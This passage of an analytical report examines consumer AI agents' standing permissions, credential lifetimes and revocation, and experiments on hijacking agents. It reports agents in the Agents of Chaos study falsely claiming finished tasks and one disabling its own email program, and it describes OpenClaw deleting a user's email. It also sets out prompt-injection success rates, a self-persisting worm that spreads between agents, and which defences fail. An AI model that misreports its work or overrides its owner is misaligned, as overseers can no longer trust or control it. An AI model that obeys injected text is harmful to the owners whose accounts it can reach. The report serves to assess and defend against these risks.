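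Estimates of how many exposed agents are vulnerable vary widely. SecurityScorecard flagged 12,812 instances as open to remote code execution, meaning an outsider could run commands on the machine. That is 32% of the instances it found, or 45% of the addresses. But SiliconANGLE and Infosecurity Magazine give its figure as 63% of deployments, and SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface*, published the same week as the research, gives 35.4%. The company updates its data every 15 minutes, which may explain some of the difference, but these percentages can't all have the same denominator. *ASTELD* repeats a report of more than 15,000 exploitable instances among the supposed 500,000, which would be 3%.

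Researchers usually count a program as vulnerable if a known flaw affects its version, whether or not anyone could exploit the flaw on that machine. Sabin likewise notes that the Censys report's findings don't establish that the exposed systems are open to attack. Checking versions works best when programs report them. Most servers running n8n, a tool businesses use to connect agents to other services, do report their version, and 76.1% of those run one with at least one critical flaw. There were 113,926 exposed n8n servers in July, about twice the number of OpenClaw panels.

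SecurityScorecard's one figure relevant to takeover is that it linked 549 of the 40,214 exposed instances, or 1.4%, to earlier breaches. Such a link suggests a past security problem on that machine or network, but it doesn't show that anyone gave the agent orders. Cloud companies also reassign addresses between customers, so the breach could have happened to a previous customer.

Çelebi (2026) reported in April that hackers had compromised more than 28,000 systems, but that figure matches SecurityScorecard's count of addresses with an exposed panel.

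### What the counted agents can reach

A scan also can't show whether an owner has connected a mailbox or only tried the software out. Many of the exposed agents may have little access to their owners' data. Cyera found that most were on rented cloud servers, and it could confidently link only a small fraction to real businesses or institutions. Cruz mentions people renting $5 servers to experiment. An agent on a newly rented server has no access to its owner's files unless the owner moves them there.

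Cyera found a server linked to a US government organisation, and Bitsight found instances in healthcare, finance and insurance. These might matter more for a takeover than thousands of hobbyists' agents because of what else the machines can reach.

Cyera also examined 1,937 user-written add-ons for OpenClaw to see what agents might be allowed to do. Of these, 336 requested access to Google Workspace (Google's mail, files and calendar) and 170 to Microsoft 365. The permissions were typically broad, such as access to a user's whole Google Drive, and the agent could reuse them without asking. More than 127 add-ons directly requested private keys or passwords. Broad permissions are therefore common among the add-ons on offer, but these figures don't measure how many people installed each one.

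Some exposed agents will probably keep running long after their owners lose interest. Censys followed four widely used business products from January 2024 to May 2026, and the share of servers running the oldest versions of each changed by about one percentage point or less. Pogorelec describes these servers as probably abandoned. OpenClaw is too new to have a similar record, but hobbyists probably maintain their servers no better than companies do.

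### What developers have published about safety testing

It matters whether anyone has tested how agents with broad access behave. Staufer and colleagues chose 30 agents from 95 candidates and searched public documents for 45 pieces of information about each. They then gave the companies four weeks to correct the results. Only four companies replied with substantive comments.

No public information was found for 227 of the 1,350 items. More than half of these gaps (135) were in safety, which accounted for only 240 of the items.

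The AI Agent Index's *Further Details* reports no disclosed internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents and no information about outside testing for 23. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* calls disclosure "dangerously lagging". Thirteen agents worked at the highest levels of autonomy, where the user mostly approves or watches. Developers had published safety evaluations of the agent itself for only four of these thirteen: ChatGPT agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. OpenAI has since withdrawn ChatGPT agent.

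A company may test an agent without publishing the results, so a blank in the Index doesn't mean that no testing took place. Staufer and colleagues also left out tests of the underlying model, so a developer that had tested its model thoroughly could still score badly. This is reasonable, because a model that behaves well in a chat window might behave differently with access to a mailbox and a browser. The Index therefore measures what outsiders can check about agents rather than how safe they are.

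The Index also stops at 31 December 2025, so it predates ChatGPT Work and Gemini's Tasks. OpenClaw, then about a month old, isn't among the 30 agents it covers. Thirteen of those 30 are business products. The Index is evidence of the industry's habits shortly before today's consumer agents became popular.

### How few companies are involved

Nearly all the agents in the Index run on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models. Apart from those three companies, only Chinese developers ran their own models. This concentration is partly due to the selection rules, which favoured large developers, and ten of the 30 agents are the three companies' own products. Even so, most of the other developers chose these models when they could have used others. The count is of products and doesn't show how many people use each one.

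This concentration matters for the takeover argument because many agents depend on the same few decisions. If one of the three companies unknowingly released a misaligned model, the model could end up in that company's own agents and in those of many other developers, who would have had even less chance to discover the problem. A trick that reliably fooled one family of models could likewise affect many developers' agents. The AI Agent Index adds that responsibility is divided among the company that supplies the model, the one that builds the agent and the one that deploys it, so it is unclear who answers for the result.

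Concentration also makes a response easier, since three companies could between them withdraw a bad model from most of these products.

That would work less well for OpenClaw, which isn't tied to those three suppliers. About half of the 63,070 instances that CyberDesserts counted were on servers rented from the Chinese companies Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu. A server's location doesn't show which model the agent uses, but it means a clean-up would need help from companies in China as well as the three American ones.

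## How agents' credentials are stored, how long they last and who can revoke them

A later model can use a permission granted today only if the credential behind it still works. A credential is anything a service accepts as proof that a request is authorized, such as a password, an access token, the cookie from a logged-in session or an API key (a code that lets a program use another company's service). Somebody grants the credential, software stores and uses it, and somebody later renews it, revokes it or forgets about it.

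Security agencies have published advice on each stage, including the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises organisations to give an agent the least access it needs for the shortest time, use temporary credentials where possible, and revoke any extra access once the task is complete, according to a list of steps reprinted by New Business. In August the NCSC added that each agent should have its own identity, according to SC Media UK. All this advice is for organisations, which may have security staff to follow it, while consumers mostly rely on whatever the vendor has built.

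### Granting access

Under OAuth, an app requests scopes, each covering one kind of access, such as reading mail or editing a calendar. In principle, an owner could let an agent read mail but not send it, but ChatGPT doesn't allow this for Google accounts. According to OpenAI's *Connecting and managing app accounts in ChatGPT*, an owner who sees a message about missing permissions has to go back and select all of them. The owner can connect Calendar without Gmail, but must approve everything the chosen apps request.

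This probably has a practical reason, since OpenAI warns workplace administrators that an action fails if its scope is missing, and that ChatGPT can't always tell which scope Google blocked. But this arrangement means an owner can narrow the agent's access only by leaving out whole apps.

ChatGPT's approval settings don't narrow the token either, and a thief who stole it could use it elsewhere without asking anyone.

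"The shortest time" is also hard to define for the newest agents. In September, OpenAI introduced dots, agents that have their own cloud computer and keep working between conversations, according to its *ChatGPT release notes*. On 2 December it made them available worldwide on the cheaper Plus plan. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* suggests using a dot to catch an unexpected rise in the owner's internet bill. A dot that does this needs access to the bills for as long as the owner has an internet connection. Ortiz (2026) reported in *Dots opens up* that dots can also sign in to websites with passwords from a password manager.

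### Where agents keep credentials

One break-in at the vendor of a hosted agent could expose many people's credentials, though a large vendor can afford staff to guard them. The credentials can also outlast the software that uses them. Grok Bot, a hosted agent from Elon Musk's xAI, has a cloud computer that the owner can rebuild with a newer version. According to xAI's *Settings and notifications*, the rebuild removes installed apps but keeps files and logins, so an owner can't rely on it to log the agent out of everything.

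The safety of a self-hosted agent's credentials depends on how the owner has set up the agent. In February, MITRE (2026), an American non-profit that maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, investigated several OpenClaw security problems. In one, a researcher had found hundreds of control panels open to the internet. The researcher could read a configuration file holding the credentials for the owner's connected apps. They could also give the agent orders through its chat window, and used this to gain full control of the container, the closed-off part of the machine where the agent ran.

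Krebs on Security describes what appears to be the same discovery by Jamieson O'Reilly, who tests companies' security by trying to break in. O'Reilly said the file contained every credential the agent used. An intruder could also alter or hide messages before the owner saw them. The owner would then be less likely to revoke the credentials in time, because they may be relying on the agent to pass on a warning about suspicious activity.

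These installations were badly configured, but MITRE's criticism of the design applies more widely. MITRE found that a single OpenClaw agent could reach files, credentials and the network, with no boundaries between them, and could use a credential without approval. The agent's memory also stored the owner's commands and text from web pages in the same way, with no expiry date and no record of which to trust. Text from a stranger's web page could therefore influence how the agent used a password long after the agent had read it.

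MITRE rated the theft of credentials from an agent's configuration as "demonstrated", a lower grade than "realized", which it gave to attacks such as malicious add-ons. So this part of the investigation is good evidence that the weakness existed, but not of how often criminals used it. The investigation dates from 9 February, when OpenClaw was less than three months old, but by default the agent still doesn't need approval to run commands.

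MITRE's suggested remedies include separating the part of an agent that reads untrusted text from the part that can take powerful actions, and having a person approve consequential actions. MITRE had no remedy yet for hostile text that switches off the agent's own security features, and listed the problem as under investigation.

### Approvals and identity

If an agent can switch off its own safeguards, the approval step is safer outside the agent. Some ChatGPT plugins for trading shares and other assets work this way. The financial provider controls the confirmation step, and the owner has to confirm each trade separately. OpenAI states that a saved app permission "is not standing permission to trade". A hijacked agent could still propose a ruinous trade, and a careless owner could confirm it, but the agent couldn't complete the trade by changing a setting in ChatGPT.

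The advice to give each agent its own identity is harder to apply to consumer agents, since much of their usefulness comes from acting as the owner. They send mail from the owner's address and use the owner's logins. Keverenge (2026) reports in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* that OpenAI plans to give dots their own email addresses. Recipients could then tell that mail came from an agent, and a mail provider could block the agent's address without blocking the owner's. The dot would still keep any access it had to the owner's mailbox.

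Websites have trouble telling agents from people. *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports findings by Cequence, which sells bot protection. In one week of October, an online marketplace received 414,210 visits from traffic that used the name of a popular consumer agent. All of the visits were to the sign-in page, and all failed. The traffic came from attackers trying stolen usernames and passwords in bulk. These visits were about one and a half times as numerous as the genuine agent visits that Cequence counted across five industries that week.

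At a large telecoms company, Cequence found agents that presented themselves as an ordinary desktop browser. Their traffic appeared on the company's websites the day after a consumer platform launched a personal agent in September, and within three weeks it grew from about 100 requests a day to between 19,000 and 32,000. The agents signed in, passed the extra identity checks and looked at bills. Cequence recognised them when a new version of the browser came out. The company's customers took about two weeks to adopt it, but the share of the agent traffic using it went from almost none to about 98% in 48 hours. That would make sense if one operator was updating many cloud browsers at once.

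If one vendor's agents began to misbehave, websites might want to block only those agents. Blocking them by name would miss any that looked like ordinary browsers, and impostors could change the name they used. Agents that connect through OAuth are much easier to block, because the service issued their tokens to a registered application and can cancel those tokens without affecting the owner's own login.

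A website that can't identify agents can still add checks to the most dangerous actions. Cequence recommends them for payments, changes of payee and changes to who controls an account. The checks would barely affect most genuine agents, since 85% of the visits in one Cequence sample only involved reading pages or comparing products.

### Renewal, and what happens when the model changes

OAuth often gives an agent two tokens. The agent sends the access token with each request, and this token commonly expires after about an hour. The agent can use the refresh token to get a new access token without asking the owner, and the refresh token may work for months or until someone revokes it. The access token's short life is therefore little protection if a thief also has the refresh token.

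Google says that people who connect another company's app can sometimes limit how long the app keeps access. Google notifies them before the access ends, and they have to extend it if they want it to continue.

Vendors probably change their models far more often than most owners review the permissions they've granted. Between 22 September and 26 October, OpenAI added GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra to ChatGPT Work. Owners can pick a model from a list, but the last of these releases changed the model some subscribers got by default. OpenAI's announcements of these models don't mention needing to reconnect accounts.

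OpenAI also moves people to a new model when it retires an old one. According to OpenAI's *Model release notes*, conversations using GPT-5.1 would automatically continue on a newer model after GPT-5.1 was withdrawn in March. OpenAI says that custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that users set up for particular purposes, also move automatically to the closest replacement.

OpenAI doesn't say in its help articles on connecting accounts, managing permissions or using Google apps what happens to an existing permission when the model changes. It does say that owners may have to approve access again in some cases, for example when a new action needs a Google scope they haven't granted. Even then, OpenAI says, existing connections stay in place. Owners are therefore asked about the data an agent can reach, but apparently not about the model that will use it. Permissions most likely carry over to a new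 model without a new request.

Other software works in much the same way. People don't approve a mail app again each time its developer rewrites part of it. But an agent's model decides what to do with the mail, so replacing the model can change the agent's behaviour much more than an ordinary update would.

In *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026) argue that under earlier schemes, someone could register an agent, build up a good reputation for it and then secretly swap the model. They propose tying an agent's identity to its model. Their scheme would record a fingerprint of the model and check the agent's behaviour against it while the agent runs. It would also link the agent to a responsible person and put a time limit on what that person has authorised.

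The scheme is for open networks in which nobody trusts a central authority, a very different situation from a vendor updating its own product. A vendor acting in good faith would register the new model. The mail provider or the owner would then know that the model had changed, but would still have to decide whether to trust it. Checking behaviour would be little help against a misaligned model that behaved normally until it had a reason not to.

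### Who can revoke access

Owners can revoke permissions, but usually only one connection at a time. In ChatGPT, they disconnect an account in the app's settings, although uninstalling a plugin can disconnect every account connected through it. Google lists the other companies that have access to an account and lets its owner remove them one by one. Some services offer a quicker way. Vista Social, a social media management tool, has a "Revoke all" button that disconnects every outside app, including AI tools such as Claude and ChatGPT.

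Disconnecting an account doesn't delete the information the agent has already saved from it. OpenAI notes that conversations, saved files and memories remain until the owner deletes them separately. A password in one of those files still works after the account is disconnected.

A vendor can disconnect all its customers at once. The platform that issued the tokens can do the same without the vendor's cooperation. If a vendor had unknowingly installed a misaligned model and was slow to accept that anything was wrong, a mail provider could cancel the vendor's tokens on its own evidence. This safeguard is missing where one company both issues the tokens and runs the agent. Google, for example, issues access to Gmail and runs Gemini, so no separate mail provider could overrule it.

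Self-hosted agents have no vendor to disconnect them. A platform could cancel their tokens if it could recognise them, but this would be difficult if each owner had registered the agent as a separate application. Sometimes the owner has to get to the machine to stop the agent. Krebs on Security recounts a social media post about one such case by Summer Yue, director of safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence laboratory. OpenClaw had begun deleting Yue's email, and Yue couldn't stop it from a phone and had to run to the computer.

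Stopping an agent leaves its tokens valid, and revoking one token leaves the agent running with any others it has. The NCSC's August advice covers both steps. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that organisations should count API keys, OAuth permissions and logged-in sessions as part of an agent's "blast radius", the damage it could do if something went wrong. Information Age quotes the NCSC as saying that developers should always be able to "pull the plug" on autonomous agents immediately, if necessary by cutting them off from the network and from the model that runs them.

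Owners of hosted agents can pause a task or disconnect an account, but only the vendor can cut off the model for everyone. Cutting off the model doesn't work if the hijacker controls the computers running it. Google suspects a hacking group linked to China of breaking into cloud accounts to run an open-weight model, according to The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026).

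### How fast thieves use stolen credentials

A large theft in August 2025 shows how long revocation can take. Hackers stole tokens held by Salesloft, the owner of Drift, an AI chat agent that businesses put on their websites. The tokens connected Drift to customers' other software, and the hackers used them to copy data from Salesforce, a service where companies keep customer records. Google knew of more than 700 organisations that might have been affected, according to The Hacker News (2025).

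McDermott's *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, a law firm's account of the case, reports that the hackers were inside Salesloft's development platform at some point between March and June. They were using the tokens to copy data by 8 August and continued until at least 18 August. Field Effect's *Threat actors target Salesforce instances via Salesloft Drift integration* (2025) reports that Salesloft confirmed the breach on 19 August and revoked all Drift's connections to Salesforce the next day, twelve days after the first known theft.

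In its first public notice, Salesloft told customers to reconnect Drift, which would cancel the old tokens, but didn't mention that the tokens had been stolen (Krebs on Security, 2025). Google warned of the theft on 26 August. A customer reading the first notice would have had little reason to check what the thieves had taken.

The stolen data included passwords and access keys for other services, and revoking Drift's tokens did not cancel those. The hackers had also used Drift tokens to get into a small number of Google Workspace mailboxes on 9 August. Google revoked the affected tokens and disabled Drift's connection to Workspace, according to Wiz's *Compromised Salesloft Drift tokens enable data theft across integrations*. Salesforce removed Drift from its app store. Wiz advised customers to replace the credentials for every service they had connected to Drift.

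Drift served businesses, but a vendor of hosted consumer agents similarly holds working tokens for many people's accounts. The case is also evidence that bulk revocation works, because Salesloft could end every connection to Salesforce within a day of confirming the breach. Most of the delay came before anyone had recognised the theft.

AI agents can make credential theft much faster. In September 2026, Google reported that attackers had used several AI agents to compromise thousands of credentials in under six hours. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* explains that the attackers, who probably wanted money, first broke into an organisation's cloud systems, then set up the agents with instructions prepared in advance. The agents fixed technical problems without a human operator, and their traffic looked legitimate because it came from the victim's own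 internet addresses.

People chose the target and wrote the instructions, so the model was not acting on its own goals. Compromising a credential is also different from using it to do damage. But the speed would be just as useful to a misaligned model. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, expects criminals to favour attacks that are "faster than we can respond to".

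Access tokens usually last less than six hours, so some would have expired before the operation finished. Refresh tokens, API keys and saved passwords can last much longer. If a defender took twelve days to respond, as Salesloft did, agents working at this speed would have time for 48 such operations. Shorter lifetimes would help most for the credentials that renew the others.

### What an expiry rule would change

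Thefts last hours or days, but the takeover argument concerns permissions that might still be in place years later, when a different model is using them. Suppose, for illustration, that owners have granted one million permissions, grant no more, and revoke 5% of the remaining ones each month. About 540,000 would remain after one year and about 292,000 after two.

The result also depends on every permission being equally likely to be revoked, which is probably too optimistic because some owners tidy up their accounts and others never look at them. If half the permissions belong to people who never revoke anything, and owners of the other half revoke 10% a month, the overall rate still starts at 5% a month. But about 540,000 permissions remain after two years, nearly twice as many as in the simpler calculation.

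A rule could instead make every permission expire after 90 days unless its owner renewed it. The table compares the two approaches, assuming nobody revokes a permission early under the expiry rule.

| Illustrative assumption | Left after one year | Left after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Owners revoke 5% each month | 540,000 | 292,000 |
| Half never revoke, half revoke 10% each month | 641,000 | 540,000 |
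| 90-day expiry, nobody renews | 0 | 0 |
| 90-day expiry, 50% renew each time | 62,500 | 3,900 |
| 90-day expiry, 90% renew each time | 656,000 | 430,000 |

If 90% of owners renew each time, the expiry rule leaves more permissions in place than revoking 5% of them each month would. The two are about equal when 86% renew. A vendor would want to make renewal as easy as possible, and owners who see the same request every three months may stop reading it. The rule would also be a nuisance for anyone who wanted an agent to keep watching their bills.

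Expiry would remove permissions people have forgotten, because only those renewed in the past 90 days would remain valid. This would do little to limit a misaligned model behind a popular hosted agent, since most of its active users would have renewed. It would help much more with self-hosted agents that nobody maintains, which are the most likely to be running an old model that is easy to fool. Those agents would lose access to their owners' accounts within three months.

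## Experiments on hijacking agents and on spread between them

An outsider can exploit an agent's standing permissions only by getting the agent to act on them. Researchers study how hard this is by attacking agents they have set up themselves, which avoids harming real owners. As recently as August 2025, Willison (2025) quoted the security expert Bruce Schneier: "We have zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks." The best models have become much harder to hijack since then, but most of their competitors are still much easier to hijack than they are.

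### How often a hidden instruction works

Gray Swan, a security company, runs public competitions in which people try to hijack AI agents. It has turned the entries into a standard test, with help from the UK AI Security Institute, its American counterpart and several developers. In each of the test's 37 scenarios, an agent works on a realistic task and reads material in which an attacker has hidden an instruction. The attack succeeds if the agent does something harmful and hard to undo, such as leaking private data, destroying files or sending money. Gray Swan chose 1,804 attacks that had worked well across different models.

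Developers publish a system card with a new model to describe how they tested it. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, a single hijacking attempt succeeded 0.1% of the time, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time. With 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 4.8% of the time against Claude Opus 5, an earlier model, and 9.2% of the time against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best result from any other developer. For most models from other developers, the rate was between 24% and 53%.

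Fable 5.1's rate comes from five successful hijackings in 7,124 runs. In 23% of the runs, a safety filter passed the task to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, as it would for a customer. The older model did about equally well.

The test uses a fixed list of attacks, and Anthropic warns that such lists can create a false sense of security. For example, Opus 5's rate after 15 attempts was 2.0% in July's version of the test, as The Decoder reported, but 4.8% in the September card, which covered nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks. A real attacker could also write an attack that isn't on any list.

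Results also vary with the kind of work. After 15 attempts, the attack success rate against Fable 5.1 was 4.1% when it operated a computer through the screen, 0.3% when it wrote code and 0.0% when it used other software tools directly. A consumer agent that books flights on an airline's website is closer to the screen-based case. The Decoder reports that Opus 5 resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios when it ran inside Anthropic's own software, though a true success rate of 2% could still produce no successes in 129 tries. OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection might never be fully solved.

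Newer models aren't always harder to fool. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* points out that Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking prompt injection, and criticises Anthropic for reporting this quietly beneath a reassuring headline. A vendor could therefore accidentally make its agent easier to hijack by upgrading it.

The September figures are also out of date for the most popular products. ChatGPT Work and Gemini's Tasks have moved to models released after the card, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced a successor to Fable 5.1 on 9 November.

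### Many attempts

An attacker can overcome a low success rate by attacking the same agent repeatedly. VentureBeat reported that when Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, controlled a computer through the screen, a single attempt worked 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the attacker had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without extra safeguards and in 57.1% with them. When the same model worked in a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed.

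If each attempt had independently had a 17.8% chance of success, the attacker would have succeeded within 20 attempts 98% of the time. The actual success rate was still under 80% after 200 attempts, so some situations must have been much harder to attack than others. Multiplying a single-attempt rate by the number of attempts will therefore usually overstate the danger to any one agent.

The other way is to attack many agents once each. Anthropic gives the example of one email sent to a thousand inboxes, which can reach every agent that summarises those inboxes. At the rate of five in 7,124, an email sent to a million agents running Fable 5.1 would hijack about 700 on average. But agents that share a model tend to be hijacked by the same text, so most emails might hijack almost no agents and an occasional one might hijack a large share.

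A model that can write thousands of different emails can easily make many hijacking attempts, but those attempts are visible. A vendor has a good chance of noticing if its agents all begin receiving strange messages, and Anthropic points out that repeated attempts make detection more likely. Its tests of determined attackers don't account for the risk of detection, and they also let the attacker practise on the exact scenarios being tested.

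### Two weeks of trying to break six agents

A standard test usually lasts for only one task, but in early 2026 *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) gave attackers two weeks. The experiment used six OpenClaw agents, four running on the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own isolated cloud machine, an email account and a place in a group chat with its owner and other people. The agents could run any command on their machines and rewrite their own instructions. Twenty AI researchers talked to them, and Shapira and colleagues encouraged the researchers to break them.

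The eleven resulting case studies include agents that obeyed strangers, disclosed sensitive information and accepted an impostor as their owner. Outsiders gained partial control of a system. Some agents passed unsafe practices on to other agents. One agent, trying to keep a secret, disabled its own email program because it had no tool for deleting a message, and nobody properly checked whether the secret was gone. In several cases, agents reported finishing a task when they hadn't.

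Five more cases describe attacks that failed. Agents recognised that a malicious instruction broadcast to several of them broke their rules. One agent refused to help forge an email, and another would not edit data directly when it was only allowed to use the proper interface. Agents also rejected an attempt at manipulation. When somebody tried to look through their configuration files, agents coordinated with each other over the suspicious request, so contact between agents can evidently spread caution as well as bad habits.

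None of these results gives a success rate. Shapira and colleagues were looking for kinds of failure that nobody had thought of, and one example is enough to show that a failure is possible. Their agents also had far more freedom than most vendors allow. But the agents had real email accounts and talked to real people, which makes the failures more convincing than ones in a simulated inbox.

The agents were surprisingly passive. OpenClaw lets an agent wake itself up at intervals to continue a long project, but these agents rarely did so. They usually asked their owners for detailed instructions, even when told to act independently, and scheduled tasks often failed to start. Software faults caused some of this. Still, anyone who had hijacked these agents in early 2026 would have had to keep telling them what to do, which would have been a serious burden with a million agents.

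### A worm made of text

Taking over agents one at a time is slow, so spread between them matters a great deal for the takeover argument. There is much less evidence about spread than about hijacking single agents. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 66 studies and looked closely at 22 that attacked agents and published materials others could inspect. Most of these tested one agent at a time, and few examined attacks that persist or move through complex groups of agents.

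The best-known early experiment is Morris II, from 2024, which simulated a worm spreading between simple email assistants. A poisoned message led an assistant to send the same text onwards. The worm never gained lasting control of an assistant, and it stopped spreading once the message dropped out of the material the assistant consulted.

In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested a more durable worm on unmodified copies of OpenClaw on a private network. They infected one agent and let it talk to a clean one. They counted a trial as a success only if the second agent saved the worm's text among its own instructions, carried out the worm's task after a restart, and passed the text on in ordinary conversation. The task was to collect information about the machine, waste its computing power, or fetch further orders from the attacker.

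The infected agent could refer the other agent to a web page, recommend an add-on from OpenClaw's public marketplace or send the text directly. The worm succeeded in 63% of 2,250 trials, which tested each combination of these three routes, three tasks and five models 50 times.

| Model | Web page | Add-on | Direct message | All routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-M2.5 | 66% | 91% | 96% | 84% |
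| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73% | 89% | 71% | 78% |
| GLM-5 | 39% | 90% | 39% | 56% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 42% | 87% | 39% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 37% | 53% | 31% | 40% |
| All models | 51% | 82% | 55% | 63% |

Most attacks on GLM-5 and Nemotron-3-Super through web pages and direct messages failed, but almost all attacks through add-ons succeeded. Apparently the models were much more likely to follow setup instructions from a package they had installed than instructions from another agent.

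Four of the five models were among the ten most used with OpenClaw on one popular service, so they were a sensible choice. None comes from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, whose models run most of the agents in the AI Agent Index. The results could be very different with those models.

Zhang and colleagues describe the worm as needing only a single message to start an infection. An infection can begin that way, but each trial allowed up to three attempts, each with up to eight turns of conversation. If the target hesitated, the infected agent argued with it. The average success rate on the first attempt was 46%. Later attempts raised the rate for DeepSeek-V3.2 from 54% to 78%, but for GLM-5 only from 48% to 56%.

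The infected agents did this arguing without human help, so even the models of early 2026 could continue a hijacking campaign once someone had started it. But people wrote the worm and planted the first copy, and people also devised the attacks in Gray Swan's competitions and in *Agents of Chaos*. These experiments are good evidence that outsiders can hijack agents, but they provide no evidence about whether a model would try to do so for its own reasons.

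In the trials by Zhang and colleagues, the worm's success seems to have depended on its task. The success rate was 69% for collecting information, 62% for wasting computing power and 57% for fetching further orders. The researchers conclude that the task made no difference, but with 750 trials of each, chance is an unlikely explanation for a gap of twelve points. The least successful task, fetching orders, is the one that matters most for a takeover, because it lets the attacker direct the agents after infecting them.

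In another 90 trials, the worm's text was still among the infected agent's instructions after five restarts, and no agent removed it.

Zhang and colleagues measured spread by following 90 chains of infection for up to five hops from one agent to the next. Chains averaged 4.8 hops through add-ons, 4.1 through web pages and 3.0 through direct messages. Many of the longer chains would probably have continued if the test had not stopped at five. Direct-message chains were shorter because each agent rewrote the text in its own words, which gradually turned orders into suggestions and made the details vaguer.

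The other two routes avoid this problem because every agent passes on the same link or add-on, but this also gives defenders something to remove. If the marketplace withdrew the add-on, infected agents would stay infected but could no longer spread the worm that way.

A version of the worm also worked on Hermes Agent, a rival to OpenClaw from a different developer. It succeeded in 57% of 60 trials with Minimax-M2.5, compared with 91% for the add-on route on OpenClaw with the same model. Zhang and colleagues had to adapt the worm because Hermes scans add-ons before installing them and blocked the original every time. They conclude that the weakness comes from this general design of agent. That is plausible, but Hermes is a fairly easy test of the conclusion because it organises an agent's instructions and memory in much the same way as OpenClaw.

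### From a chain to an epidemic

Zhang and colleagues also estimated how far the worm might spread among 40,000 OpenClaw agents if each was in contact with five others each round. If owners cleaned up 5% of infected agents per round, at least 95% of the agents would end up infected, whichever model they used. If owners cleaned up half of the infected agents per round, 37% to 58% of all agents would end up infected.

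These results depend much more on the assumptions than on the experiment. The estimate assumes that the agents mix freely and that they can catch the worm again immediately after a clean-up because their owners have learned nothing from it. At its average success rate, the worm dies out with one contact per round and the faster clean-up. Zhang and colleagues didn't measure how many other agents a typical OpenClaw agent talks to. Many may talk to none, since plenty of owners use an agent only in private chats. The figure of 40,000 is also doubtful, because Censys counted more than twice as many exposed control panels in the same month.

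Zhang and colleagues expect the worm to spread more slowly in practice. A busy channel would bury its messages among many others, people might notice an agent asking its neighbours to change their instructions, and some platforms would shorten or remove the text.

A worm keeps growing only if each infected agent infects more than one other on average. At Kimi-K2.5's success rate of 40%, three contacts per agent are enough. At 0.1%, Fable 5.1's rate for a single attempt in Gray Swan's test, it would take more than a thousand. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because Gray Swan's test used an instruction hidden in a task, while the Kimi-K2.5 rate comes from long conversations with a persistent neighbour. Even so, better models would probably protect far more against worms than against mass emails. At the lower rate, someone who emailed a million agents directly would still hijack several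 hundred, but a worm would die out unless each infected agent wrote to more than a thousand strangers, which would look very much like spam.

### What stopped the worm

Zhang and colleagues also tested defences, starting with written rules that an owner can add to the agent's instructions. Across the four models they tested, the worm succeeded 65% of the time without such rules. General advice to be careful reduced this to 55%. Telling the agent to treat outside text as data, never as instructions, gave 53%, which is not meaningfully different from 55%. The strictest rules told the agent not to change its own instructions at a stranger's request, and the worm still succeeded 37% of the time.

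This happened mainly because the agent read the owner's rule and the worm's text in the same place and gave them equal weight. It then often followed whichever was more specific. OpenClaw correctly calls such rules soft guidance.

OpenClaw also has controls that work outside the model, including the sandbox and a restriction on which commands the agent can run. The table gives the share of trials in which the worm completed each stage.

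| Defence | Saved itself | Ran its task | Passed itself on |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 71% | 76% |
| Restricted commands | 75% | 0% | 70% |
| Sandbox | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Restricting the commands agents could run stopped the worm from carrying out its task but hardly affected its spread. Agents could still edit their own instructions, because OpenClaw handles those edits separately from commands. Zhang and colleagues call these infected agents "asymptomatic carriers". An owner would see nothing wrong, and the worm would become active again if the owner later relaxed the restriction.

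The sandbox stopped the worm on every model, whichever route it took. Inside the sandbox, the agent could change only a temporary copy of its files, which OpenClaw discarded at the end of the session, so the worm couldn't persist. The protection didn't depend on the model recognising an attack, so even a cleverly written worm would have failed unless it could break out of the sandbox.

Hardly anyone seems to use OpenClaw's sandbox, though. In April 2026, Zhang and colleagues collected the OpenClaw configuration files they could find on GitHub. Of the 82 they could read, none had the sandbox switched on, and only three restricted commands. But 51 required a login to reach the agent, so their owners had thought about security. A login keeps intruders out of the control panel, but it doesn't stop a worm that arrives as a message in an ordinary chat.

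People who publish their configuration files may not be typical owners, and only 14 of the files came from agents that appeared to be running. Even if those 14 were a random sample, up to 23% of running agents could be using the sandbox. The true share is probably low, though, because the sandbox is off by default and most people don't change defaults.

Owners also have practical reasons to avoid these controls. One reported spending 20 to 30 minutes a day approving commands and went back to an older version. Others found that they had accidentally approved much more when they approved one harmless command. Zhang and colleagues recommend turning the sandbox on by default. This looks like the easiest improvement available, although some owners would switch it off once it got in their way.

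### What carries over to hosted agents

Hosted agents have the same basic weakness and the same kinds of permissions for an attacker to misuse. The worm's method of survival may not work on them, because it needed an agent that could rewrite its own startup instructions. The most successful route also needed a marketplace that checks add-ons only with automated malware scans. A vendor can disallow both. But many hosted agents save memories and files between tasks, and none of these experiments tested whether a worm could survive in those.

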